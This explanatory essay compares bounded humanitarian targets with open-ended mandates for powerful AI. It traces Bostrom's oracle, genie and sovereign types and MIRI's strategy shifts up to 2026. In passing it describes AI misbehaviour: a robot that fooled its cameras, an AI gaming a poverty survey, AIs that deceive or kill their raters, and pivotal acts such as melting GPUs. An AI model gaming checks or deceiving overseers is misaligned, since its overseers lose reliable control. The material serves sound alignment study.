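# Narrow Humanitarian Targets and Open-Ended Mandates for Powerful AI

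## What is being compared: a task with an end and a mandate without one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Much of it concerns how to give a powerful AI any goal at all and make it keep to that goal. People who managed that would still have to decide which goal to give. They could choose a bounded target, which is limited in place, time and effort and is finished once the world reaches a specified state. Or they could choose an open-ended mandate, an instruction with no finishing point, no fixed list of means and no limit on the areas it covers.

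Suppose a group has an AI that plans, does science and runs organisations better than any human can, and the group wants to use it for human welfare. The group could ask the AI to "halve the share of people in extreme poverty by 2040". This request has a date, a quantity and a line between success and failure, much like the Millennium Development Goals, eight goals the United Nations set for 2015. The group could instead ask it to "do what is best for humanity". This request has no endpoint, and the AI would have to work out what is good for people, whose good comes first when interests conflict, and whether to start with poverty, disease, war or something nobody has thought of asking for.

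In practice, the work might overlap a good deal. An AI with the mandate could well begin by reducing poverty, and an AI with the poverty target might end up dealing with wars, tariffs and harvests. But the target justifies an action only if it helps lower the share of people in poverty by 2040, while the mandate justifies any action the AI judges good for people, in any area and at any date.

### Bostrom's four types

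Much of the vocabulary for this choice comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI that far exceeds human abilities. In chapter 10, Bostrom sorts such systems into four types, or "castes".

An oracle is a system that answers questions. A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle for arithmetic, but Bostrom is mainly interested in one that could take questions on any subject. In the strictest version, designers load a single question into the machine's memory before they start the program, and the program ends once it delivers the answer. They reset the machine before asking another question.

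A genie carries out a high-level command and then "pauses to await the next command". Bostrom thinks that a good genie would follow the intention behind a command instead of its literal wording, as an excellent butler does. A sovereign has "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world", and its objectives are "broad and possibly very long-range". The last type, the tool, is software not designed to pursue goals, like a spreadsheet or a flight control system, but it would be far more capable and flexible.

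In these terms, the poverty target is an order for a genie, and "do what is best for humanity" is a job for a sovereign. Bostrom thought the border between the two was rather thin, because a sovereign whose only goal was to obey the spirit of the commands people would have given a genie would behave like a genie to an onlooker. An oracle can also stand in for a genie if its users ask for step-by-step instructions and then follow them. The types therefore differ less in what they could eventually bring about than in the precautions that suit them. Engineers can box an oracle, cutting it off from the world except for its answers. They can box a genie only in part, for example by confining its work to one sealed space, and they cannot box a sovereign at all. Much the same is true of domesticity, Bostrom's term for giving the AI modest aims, such as using only the resources its designers have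 set aside for it.

The word "oracle" is still used, though language models have made its meaning less clear. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to systems that answer questions and pursue no goals of their own, but adds that a question-answering model that interacts with a persistent world is already an agent, even though it acts only by producing text.

### What counts as a task

Bostrom's types classify machines, whereas the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes kinds of goal. His definition of a task appears in *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment. A task is a goal that an AI can satisfy "as fully as possible" by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. If an AI could always fulfil the goal a little better by working longer, the goal is not a task. Painting one car pink is therefore a task, but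 "make as many paperclips as possible" is not, because it covers paperclips anywhere and at any future time, and more effort always yields more of them.

A task AI is a powerful AI that carries out human orders of limited scope, one after another. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* equates this design with Bostrom's genie and contrasts it with his sovereign. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.) The entry also counts oracles as a kind of task AI, whereas Bostrom treats them as a separate category. Each order has an end, but the series need not have one, so a task AI might stay in service for decades.

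The poverty target is only partly a task by Yudkowsky's standard. It has a deadline and a defined end state, but it covers the whole world and sets no limit on the AI's effort or methods. To be a task in the strict sense, it would also need a specified region, a budget and perhaps a list of permitted methods. Adding the same limits to "do what is best for humanity" would make it a different request.

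The definition also applies to processes within an AI. An AI whose overall goal is a task may still contain a process that tries to improve, say, its use of memory as far as possible, and that process would be open-ended. A limited goal may also fail to limit the AI's work, a problem Yudkowsky illustrates with an enchanted broomstick filling a cauldron.

### Four properties that vary separately

Words like "genie" and "task AI" suggest several properties at once. One commenter on Arbital's definition reported that people hearing "task AI" for the first time think of a machine that does not act on its own, whereas Yudkowsky's meaning includes machines that do. It helps to distinguish how broad the goal is, how general the AI's abilities are, how much it does without asking, and how long it runs.

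A target and a mandate differ in how wide the goal is, which people easily mistake for how general the AI's abilities are. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. The single-question oracle is an extreme case of broad ability with a narrow goal, since it could master any subject but has only one answer to give. A more familiar case is a large language model that can write software, translate poetry and discuss tax law, but is asked only to check a comma.

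A weak system can also be given a wide mandate. If someone types "do what is best for humanity" into a small language model on a phone, the instruction is as wide as it was for the imaginary AI above, but the result is a few paragraphs of advice. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists small language models among systems that are general but neither autonomous nor very capable. Its other examples include an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, which is capable but narrow. A sovereign does not have to be powerful either. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter that Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group in 2014, points out that an AI that held down an office job and never took over the world would still be a sovereign.

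Grace uses "oversight" to mean the degree to which people keep an ongoing say in an AI's actions. She suggests that oversight and self-direction can broadly substitute for each other, since a machine has to direct itself less when people direct it more. This does not tie oversight to how broad the goal is. A commenter on her guide offered self-driving cars as present-day sovereigns, and the example shows how easily the two are confused. A self-driving car decides at every junction without consulting its passenger, but its goal is to reach one address, and it has finished when it arrives. By Bostrom's definitions it looks more like a genie. Bostrom also notes that if designers could make a genie describe the likely results of a command and wait for confirmation, they could do the same with a sovereign, so even an AI with the widest possible mandate might ask permission before every step.

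How long a system runs is also separate from how broad its goal is. A thermostat serves one narrow goal for decades. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced Dots, agents that work without a break toward a user's goals, even after the user has closed the chat, but still ask for approval before sensitive actions. The same month, in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), the company offered developers infrastructure to keep agents running reliably for days, whatever the goal. Running for a long time is also different from planning far ahead. *From AGI to ASI* describes "myopic" systems, which optimise only for immediate or near-term reward. Such a system could run for years without ever planning a week ahead.

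These properties can occur in any combination. "Do what is best for humanity, check with me before each step, and stop on Friday" is an open-ended mandate with close supervision and a short time limit. "Halve extreme poverty by 2040 and consult nobody" is a target with a defined end, but it allows more than thirteen years of unsupervised work.

### Utility functions, expected utility and indicators

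Theorists usually write goals down as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For the poverty target the rule could be very simple: an outcome scores 1 if the share of people in extreme poverty in 2040 is at most half of today's, and 0 if it is not. Because an AI cannot be sure what a plan will lead to, it needs a way to score plans as well as outcomes. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the plan leads there, and adds up the results. This sum is the plan's expected utility:

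$$E[U \mid \pi] = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

Here $\pi$ is the plan, $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, and $U(o)$ is the utility of an outcome.

Small differences in the utility function can reverse the choice of plan. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to cut the share of people in extreme poverty by 55 percent, while a gamble has a 50 percent chance of ending extreme poverty and otherwise cuts it by only 20 percent. Under the rule that scores 1 for cutting poverty by at least half and 0 otherwise, the cautious plan has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble 0.5. If utility is instead the size of the cut, the cautious plan scores 0.55 and the gamble 0.60, the average of 1 and 0.2. Someone who said "reduce extreme poverty" might have meant either rule.

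A utility function also doesn't specify how the AI uses the scores. A maximizer always picks the plan with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any plan that passes a set threshold, which is 0.95 in Arbital's example.

Nobody can write down the function for "do what is best for humanity" in a line. The AI would have to work out the scores for itself, perhaps from what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which is the idea behind Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Developers don't write such functions for today's language-model agents either, but instruct them in words. The formalism is still useful because it requires people to specify exactly which outcomes count and by how much, which ordinary language lets them skip.

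The poverty target also shows the difference between a goal and its indicator. The goal is that people should have enough to eat, a roof, medicine and some security. The indicator is the statistic officials use to judge success, typically the share of people whose daily consumption falls below a fixed line in household surveys. A family that moves from just under the line to just over it drops out of the count, though its life has hardly changed. A much poorer family may double what it consumes and stay in the count, and a household survey can entirely miss people who sleep in the street. It therefore matters a great deal whether a utility function refers to how people live or to the published figure, since an AI can raise its score on the published figure by changing the survey. The mandate comes with no indicator, but anyone who wants to check the AI's progress will need some statistic,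 such as life expectancy or reported happiness, and that statistic will also be an imperfect measure of the goal.

### Longer work between human checks

When a chatbot worked on a request for a few seconds and a person read every answer, it made little practical difference how broad the request was, because the user could correct a bad answer in the next message. An agent that works longer between checks makes more of its decisions guided only by the original instruction.

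Agents increasingly work this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined coding agents in the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of assignments that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October from 13 to 35 percent for work estimated to take a person four to eight hours, and from 23 to 46 percent for work estimated to take two to four hours.

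The hours in these figures are hours of human effort, as they are in the "time horizon" used by the evaluation organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers estimate how long each test task takes a human expert, fit a curve to an agent's successes and failures, and read off the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) puts the best horizons measured by 2026 at more than ten hours, and those for 80 percent reliability at several times less. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against taking a ten-hour horizon to mean that an agent can work unattended for ten hours. METR's measurements also come from software tasks with specifications that someone can check, so the horizon measures bounded work and cannot be applied to "do what is best for humanity", which has no human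 completion time.

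## How alignment researchers moved from a sovereign to a task AI, 2000 to 2026

Much of the debate over whether a powerful AI should have an open-ended mandate or a limited task took place in and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley, California. Its founders set out in 2000 to build an AI that would be good for humanity in whatever role it held. By 2017 MIRI expected the safest route to involve an AI that did only a few limited jobs, and since 2023 it has wanted governments to stop anyone from building smarter-than-human AI.

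### A Friendly AI for any role, 2000 to 2013

Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI (2024) recalled in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They also expected to build it themselves, and soon. In an early text quoted in the forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, the institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

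*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the first long account of how such an AI should behave. By "Friendly AI" Yudkowsky meant AI that makes plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. He did not limit it to one job. A perfectly Friendly AI would do whatever was friendliest in the role people asked it to take, whether that was running a city's traffic or becoming the "operating system" of a solar system. The second role is that of a sovereign, a term Bostrom introduced in 2014. Yudkowsky's shorthand for the result was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

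He ruled out any safety measure that relied on the AI having limited intelligence, since he expected such measures to work for a while and then fail completely. He also hoped for an AI that would act well even if every one of its programmers was wrong about what that meant. Narrow requests worried him less than they did later. In one story he discussed, people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. He argued that everyone who hears the story recognises that the AI has behaved badly, so designers who could give an AI the same understanding might not have to compromise.

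MIRI says it turned to the alignment problem around 2003, after Yudkowsky had concluded that intelligence does not by itself produce morality. The change was probably more gradual, because he had already written in 2001 that a failure could do arbitrarily large harm. In 2004 he proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which was still a goal for an AI with the widest possible remit but took its standard of good behaviour from humanity's considered wishes instead of from the programmers.

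From about 2006 to 2012 the institute worked mainly on building communities of people interested in reasoning and in risks to human survival. In 2013 it took its present name, MIRI, and turned to mathematical research. That year its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, published the wording of its new bylaws, which was a compromise between him and Yudkowsky. The bylaws listed research, raising awareness and giving advice among MIRI's purposes. They also included building a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals, but only "as necessary".

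In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky told Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei that civilisation was not dealing with AI friendliness on its own, "so our mission: just go do it". He added that the AI did not have to come out of "MIRI's basement", but it would have to come from a project that had worked with extreme care from the beginning. He had little hope of going to some other project thirty years later and giving it results that would make its AI safe.

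Steinhardt and Amodei questioned this. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work people did, the later in a project they could apply it. Amodei doubted that an AI was dangerous merely because it contained parts, such as a vision system, that nobody fully understood. The whole exchange was about how to build the AI, not whether its goal should be broad or limited.

### The first AI gets a smaller job, 2014 to 2017

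Muehlhauser mentioned in the same conversation that he was starting a reading group on a nearly finished draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book came out in 2014, and its distinction between genies and sovereigns gave MIRI's researchers a way to ask how broad the first AI's goal should be. In his Arbital entries of 2015 and 2016, Yudkowsky advised researchers to think about sovereigns first but to build a task AI. Another researcher later explained why thinking about sovereigns is useful. A design that would be disastrous in an AI running the world is probably also bad for one doing a very difficult task, because both depend on many of the same things.

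Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* records that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring technical work on task-based AGI. The aim was an AI that people could safely ask to paint every car on Earth pink, and that would stop once it had done so. The entry gives several reasons to think such an AI would be safer than a sovereign, chiefly that it can consult its users and needs less power and a less complete grasp of human values.

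MIRI (2017) gave the fullest public statement of the new view in December 2017, when it set out its "strategic background" in a fundraising appeal. MIRI worked backwards from the outcome it wanted to what people could do at the time. In the resulting plan, leading developers first choose kinds of AI that people can understand and align. A cautious project with good security and a technological lead then builds a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities it needs for the job. The project uses it to automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, which produce a technology that ends the "acute risk period", the time in which somebody's AI could cause a catastrophe. In the stable period that follows, people can improve their judgement and perhaps solve alignment for fully autonomous AI. Only then would humanity settle on the long-run future it wants and bring it about.

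MIRI therefore postponed the sovereign but did not abandon it. It thought people could say very little with confidence about what a good long-run future would be, and that anyone who hurried to lock in one version would probably make catastrophic mistakes in both choosing it and carrying it out. In 2001 Yudkowsky had hoped for an AI that could correct its makers' philosophy, but by 2017 MIRI wanted people to do the philosophy themselves, after a limited AI had given them time.

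MIRI's researchers called a task of this kind a pivotal act, meaning a single, limited task whose large effects would durably reduce the danger from other AI projects. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, remembers colleagues discussing whether an AI might melt all GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars instead, they told her that the act had to be much bigger. Halving extreme poverty would not have qualified either, since every other AI project would have kept running. MIRI's case for a task AI therefore only partly supports giving an AI humanitarian targets, because MIRI wanted the first system to have a limited goal but reserved that system for safety work.

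Some readers took the eight steps for MIRI's own plan. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that the steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". Its research concerned the earliest step, helping developers choose approaches they could align. He also corrected people who had read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned". He wrote that developers should work as hard as they could on safety while also limiting the system's abilities. He added that a good plan should work, or fail safely, even if the system turned out much smarter than intended, a condition close to the one Yudkowsky had set in 2001.

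A commenter named Issa wrote to Bensinger that MIRI had gone from "build a Sovereign" to building a task AI first and had never explained why. Bensinger had already said that some of MIRI's strategic thinking was sensitive and that the staff had repeatedly failed to put it into words they felt comfortable publishing. The 2017 statement includes reasons for building a limited system first but no account of what had persuaded MIRI, so the change is hard to assess from outside. Later writers often treated the conclusion as obvious. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* calls a sovereign "pretty great" but adds that nobody realistically expects to get one on the first try or the thousandth.

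### From research to a halt, 2017 to 2024

MIRI also changed how it did research. Its *2017 in Review* (2018) called 2017 a "big transitional year", in which the organisation took up projects with much more programming and experiment and began recruiting engineers. Nate Soares, then executive director, later said the part that excited him most was the search for new foundations for AI that people could align. These would not depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train neural networks.

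In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure why it had failed. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting less concrete progress than expected and a search for "new angles of attack".

This result has little bearing on the choice between a task and a mandate, because the failed research was meant to make powerful AI understandable enough to align, and a sovereign would have needed that at least as much as a task AI. MIRI had lost confidence that anyone could align even a task AI in time. Yudkowsky said so in a September 2021 chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. A participant asked why a few coordinated projects could not build an AI aligned with its users and use it to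 prevent catastrophe. Yudkowsky answered that an AI strong enough to stop the next group was too hard to align in the three months to two years before that group built its own.

He was no more hopeful about politics. When another participant asked about stirring up public fear of AI research, he wondered what the delay would be for "if we all die at the end", and expected officials to use the fear to justify building AI first. He had long distrusted political remedies. The contents list of *Creating Friendly AI* marks both regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign.

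Within two years MIRI had made a halt its main objective. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI said it did so because it had even less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had responded better than expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader opened by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought political efforts "very unlikely to save us", but knew of no plan with better odds.

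MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that broad public communication and policy change were now the top priority. The next month, MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) stated that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide "before it is too late". MIRI's Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the order of priorities in a footnote to the strategy update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength over the longer run and that officials lacked technical arguments more than philosophical ones.

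### The dispute over the old plan

Late in 2025 the computer engineer Wei Dai reopened an argument he had been having with Yudkowsky since 2004. MIRI abandoned its old plan because alignment proved too hard, but Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) argues that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had been easy, and that people could have known this.

He gave five reasons. MIRI relied on its own theory of what morality is, a subject on which philosophers disagree. A small team could never be confident of having found every hidden safety problem, so only a reckless team would have switched the AI on. Success would have put world-altering power in the hands of a few people, and most others, had they known, would not have trusted them with it. The plan predictably inspired others to join the race, including DeepMind and OpenAI. It also drowned out people who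 wanted to slow AI down.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, defended the plan, though he called his answer one quarter devil's advocacy. He thought Wei Dai had failed to separate the decision to build a Friendly AI from the decision to talk loudly about superintelligence, and that only the talking could have sped up the race. He guessed that DeepMind's founders never expected MIRI to build anything powerful. He accepted the other four problems but thought any project that builds superintelligence will have them, including an international one run by committees. They were therefore a reason to reject the plan only if there was a better alternative. Wei Dai had long favored a different approach, which was to delay AI and increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people, for instance by embryo selection. Byrnes doubted that this would help, since today's geniuses have done more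 to advance unsafe AI than safe AI.

Others disputed whether the plan had existed. Wei Dai first described it as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but changed this to "world-altering" after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected. Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He thought they were trying to make progress on alignment, build a public field around it and improve the judgement of important decision-makers. He considered publishing advice for whoever builds a superintelligence very different from planning to take over the world. He conceded that he knew much less about the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential.

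The older documents favour Wei Dai's account of the early period. In a video first posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that Yudkowsky usually described MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", as the creator. But MIRI's bylaws that year made building an AI a last resort, and by October Yudkowsky was leaving open who would build it. The evidence for the years after 2013 is thinner. Taylor recalled that her colleagues thought a pivotal act required an aligned task AI, and she pointed out that Yudkowsky admits in his Arbital entry that such an AI would remain a temptation to its users for as long as they had it. She was not sure to what extent MIRI itself intended to perform the act.

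The date of the switch is also uncertain. One commenter remembered an intentional change "around 2016" but was not confident of the year. The published texts fit that date, but they also fit a change a year or two earlier, after Bostrom's draft began to circulate and before Yudkowsky wrote his Arbital entries. The switch is hard to date partly because the terms changed. Wei Dai noted that people in the debate began calling the Friendly AI a "sovereign" only later, to distinguish it from task AIs and oracles, so nobody in 2004 or 2011 announced a plan to build a "sovereign".

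Yudkowsky's first plan was to speed up AI and trust it to be good, and his second was the sovereign. Wei Dai argued that because Yudkowsky had abandoned both as serious mistakes, after what Wei Dai saw as years of delay, people should also suspect his third plan, the task AI. Habryka thought Wei Dai overstated Yudkowsky's confidence. He quoted an old passage in which Yudkowsky declined to say with confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancing human intelligence, and said he might switch jobs if a better route appeared. Habryka also recalled the researcher Carl Shulman's prediction that a small, careful team would be able to stop if it could not show its design to be safe, and he thought MIRI had done this.

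Past errors are a reason to check the third idea carefully, but they don't show a specific flaw in it. Wei Dai's more direct objection was that nobody had named a good task. If an AI destroyed all the GPUs, companies would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. Dai said Yudkowsky really had a different task in mind, which he had kept secret, but Dai thought that task had similar problems. A task AI would also depend on unsettled philosophy, such as decision theory, though less than a sovereign would.

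The researcher who had arrived in 2015 agreed that the task AI was a bad plan, but only because it was so difficult, and thought that using a solution might be right if it stood up to comprehensive scrutiny. Wei Dai thought a small team working fast and in secret could not provide that scrutiny. He pointed to cryptography, where researchers have broken systems years after publishing security proofs for them, because the proofs rested on a wrong assumption about what an attacker could do. His comparison counts against any secret project, whatever goal it gives its AI, and most strongly against plans that allow only one attempt.

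### Positions in 2026

MIRI went into 2026 still seeking an international ban, which Habryka describes as a pivotal act, though one for governments to carry out. Critics still bring up MIRI's earlier failures. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked which past projects the staff now considered justifiable failures, and what those projects showed about the team's competence to run new ones. In the discussion of the 2024 strategy, another critic thought MIRI had given up on research too early, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the core problem, and many of them shared the same assumptions.

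MIRI and Wei Dai now have similar views on what to do next. Wei Dai wants to pause or slow AI to buy time, as he did twelve years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability, but should first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. Neither side proposes building a task AI or a sovereign soon.

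MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, and would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky expects a halt to gain perhaps a decade or two at most, after which people would need another plan.

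## The case for limited tasks first

A halt would only postpone the choice between a task and a mandate, because whoever eventually built a very capable AI would still have to give it something to do. In Arbital, Yudkowsky advised building a task AI first. He thought that aiming for a task AI instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", while leaving the AI strong enough to protect the world from other AI projects. He gave four reasons, and his example of a task, "cure cancer", can illustrate all of them.

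### Four reasons

A task AI can consult its users before it starts and while it works. An AI told to cure cancer might ask whether a drug that leaves patients infertile counts as a cure, or whether it may try a risky treatment on volunteers. Bostrom pointed out that a sovereign could ask permission too, but its users would find it harder to answer. Doctors and patients can say which side effects they would accept, whereas hardly anyone can judge a plan for the next thousand years.

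Consultation only helps if the AI detects that an instruction is ambiguous. In an example from Arbital, someone photographs camouflaged tanks on sunny days and empty forest on cloudy ones. A program that learns from these pictures may settle on "bright picture" as the intended concept, because that is the simplest rule that fits, and then it has no reason to ask. Consultation also takes people's time. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that an AI that needed a person for every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical.

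Designers can also limit a task AI's abilities to what its task requires, while a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes the aim as keeping the AI from running a dangerous search, which is safer than running the search and hoping for a good answer. An AI built for cancer research needs to know a great deal about cells and much less about how to persuade people, so its designers might forbid it to model human minds in detail.

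This faces two obstacles. First, more knowledge and computing power help with almost any goal, including cancer research, so the AI would keep finding reasons to acquire them and its designers would have to suppress the tendency everywhere. Second, general intelligence does not come in separate modules that engineers can set to different strengths. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. Similarly, an AI that can design a molecule to kill tumour cells can probably design one to kill healthy cells.

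A limited task also has an end, after which further effort should gain the AI nothing. "Cure cancer" could easily fail that condition, since people will keep developing cancer. "Find a treatment that cures nine in ten cases of pancreatic cancer in a trial of this size" comes much closer to meeting it.

Yudkowsky's last reason is that one safe result may be easier to describe than everything people value. The AI has to understand that a cure must not kill the patients or do other damage, but it doesn't need a view on how to weigh liberty against equality or on how many people there should be. In a discussion with Christiano under the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky gave a probability of more than 50 percent that a sovereign is much harder to build safely. He allowed that nearly all the difficulty might instead lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify and to keep doing it after it changes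 itself. In that case a sovereign might be only 1 percent harder, and starting with a task would gain very little.

### What "just paint all cars pink" has to exclude

Describing even one safe result takes a lot of detail. In Arbital's example of painting every car on Earth pink, much of the difficulty is in making the AI *just* paint the cars.

The AI first has to learn what the goal is. If its makers hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and tell it to "do this", it receives only pixels. It might try to get more pink pixels into the camera, or to make the programmers show it more pictures. A commenter on the entry relayed a real case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to bring about what it recognised as success. The robot held the block where it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot,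 though it was far away. The commenter thought the group had solved this by giving the robot the positions of its own joints.

An AI that understands the goal must still avoid overdoing it. It must not fill the universe with tiny pink cars, build a second AI that does so, or paint everything in sight in case some of it counts as a car. It must not use white paint that only looks pink under pink light. If its designers tell it to change as little else as possible, it must not comply by freezing everything within reach, or by altering people's brains so that they don't notice the new colour.

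The AI also must not shoot or run over anyone standing between the painter and a car, or use poisonous paint because it costs less. An abort button must stop both the AI and anything it has set in motion, including any tiny self-copying machines it was building to do the painting. The AI should not improve itself or take control of more resources than the job needs, and it should ask before developing any new technology.

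Yudkowsky called this list preliminary. Nearly every item depends on what people would object to, and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy based an objection on that fact. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), she doubted that a task is easier to describe than humanity's wishes. The full request behind "put a strawberry on a plate" is to do it without undesirable side effects, and "undesirable" is complicated to define. By contrast, "what this agent wants" might have a fairly short mathematical definition, which an AI could apply to human beings. John Wentworth, another researcher, similarly thought that nobody could define a limited impact without saying which changes people care about.

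Yudkowsky answered that Kosoy's approach would be fine if humans had a utility function and somebody knew it. As things are, designers would have to train an AI on ordinary situations and rely on it to infer what people want in extraordinary ones. They would have nothing to check its answers against, since an AI that clever could fool the people who rate it, or kill them. He thought this much harder than training an AI to accept correction.

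Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to avoid the problem by limiting what the AI thinks about. It might, for example, consider only one small cube of space and build a machine there. Wentworth replied that an AI that worked hard on a one-metre cube and ignored everything outside it would at the very least release a destructive amount of heat. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening with the smartest AI that physics allows, but he was imagining one only slightly smarter than people. He suggested putting the cube in Antarctica or perhaps on the Moon, with people watching for toxic waste. He had a hunch that this kind of control over an AI's thoughts would get humanity at least 80 percent of the way to saving the world, but he knew of no line of research that would provide it.

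Bensinger's proposal shortens the description of a task by moving the work away from people. That could suit a factory for tiny machines, and perhaps the laboratory stage of cancer research, but relieving poverty involves people and can't be done inside a sealed cube. The claim that tasks are easier to describe is therefore weakest for humanitarian targets. It may still hold for them, because a sovereign would have to understand poverty too, along with everything else.

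### A goal that is 95 percent right

Designers will probably make mistakes whichever kind of goal they choose, so it matters what an AI does with a goal that is nearly right. Bensinger argued in the same discussion that rushing CEV and getting it only 95 percent correct would create far larger "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) than doing the same with a limited task. He had in mind tasks like placing two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate, which requires extraordinary engineering but hardly any knowledge of people.

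He did not spell out the reason, but it is probably that an AI told to give people what they want has people at the centre of its plans. If it is slightly wrong about what they want, it might keep them alive in a condition they would hate. An AI that is slightly wrong about strawberries might kill people, but it has no reason to keep them alive and suffering.

Kosoy asked how a nearly correct CEV would produce such suffering. She could imagine an AI that realised people want some pain to exist and created far too much of it, or one that realised people don't want to die and preserved them forever without any sensation. Neither seemed very likely to her. When she asked how large Bensinger thought the risk was, he confirmed that he meant it was small but terrifying anyway. His argument therefore compares two small probabilities. Because it concerns suffering rather than extinction, it gives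 someone who worries mainly about human survival little reason to prefer a limited task.

Wentworth pointed out that "95 percent correct" can mean two very different things. Suppose that $U(x)$ is the true value of an outcome $x$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the AI maximizes an estimate of it, $\hat{U}(x)$. If the estimate is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the outcome the AI chooses, $\hat{x}$, cannot be much worse than the best one, $x^*$:

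$$U(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; \hat{U}(\hat{x}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat{U}(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; U(x^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because the AI picked $\hat{x}$ for having the highest estimate. With an error of at most 0.05 everywhere, people lose at most 0.10. Wentworth put the loss at 5 percent, which is slightly too low, but he was right that such an AI would do reasonably well.

Suppose the estimate is exact for 95 of 100 outcomes and wildly wrong for the other five. If one of those five is a disaster that the estimate ranks above everything else, a maximizer will choose it whenever it can, despite the estimate's 95 percent accuracy.

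This applies to tasks as well. A description of a pink car that is right in 95 percent of cases can also fail completely if the AI searches hard enough to find the mistake. In Bensinger's comparison, the protection comes from two conditions he attached to the task, which are that the AI has a low impact and does not model its operators. His argument therefore supports limiting what an AI can affect and think about more than it supports narrow goals themselves. An AI working to reduce poverty could hardly meet the second condition in full, because it would have to predict how people, including its operators, earn, spend and vote.

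The argument also depends on time being short. Bensinger thought it was unrealistic to expect a working CEV within a few months or years of the first AGI, and he expected someone else to destroy the world within that time unless a limited AI prevented it. Kosoy hoped that researchers would understand alignment well before anyone could build AGI. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, wanted them to work out in advance how to implement CEV and spread the theory widely, so that whoever built the first AGI would know what to do with it. Bensinger replied that a shortage of time hurts the harder plan most, and he thought CEV was much harder. But he was comparing two rushed projects, so his comparison would not settle which plan is better if people had plenty of time.

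### Why the first task is not poverty relief

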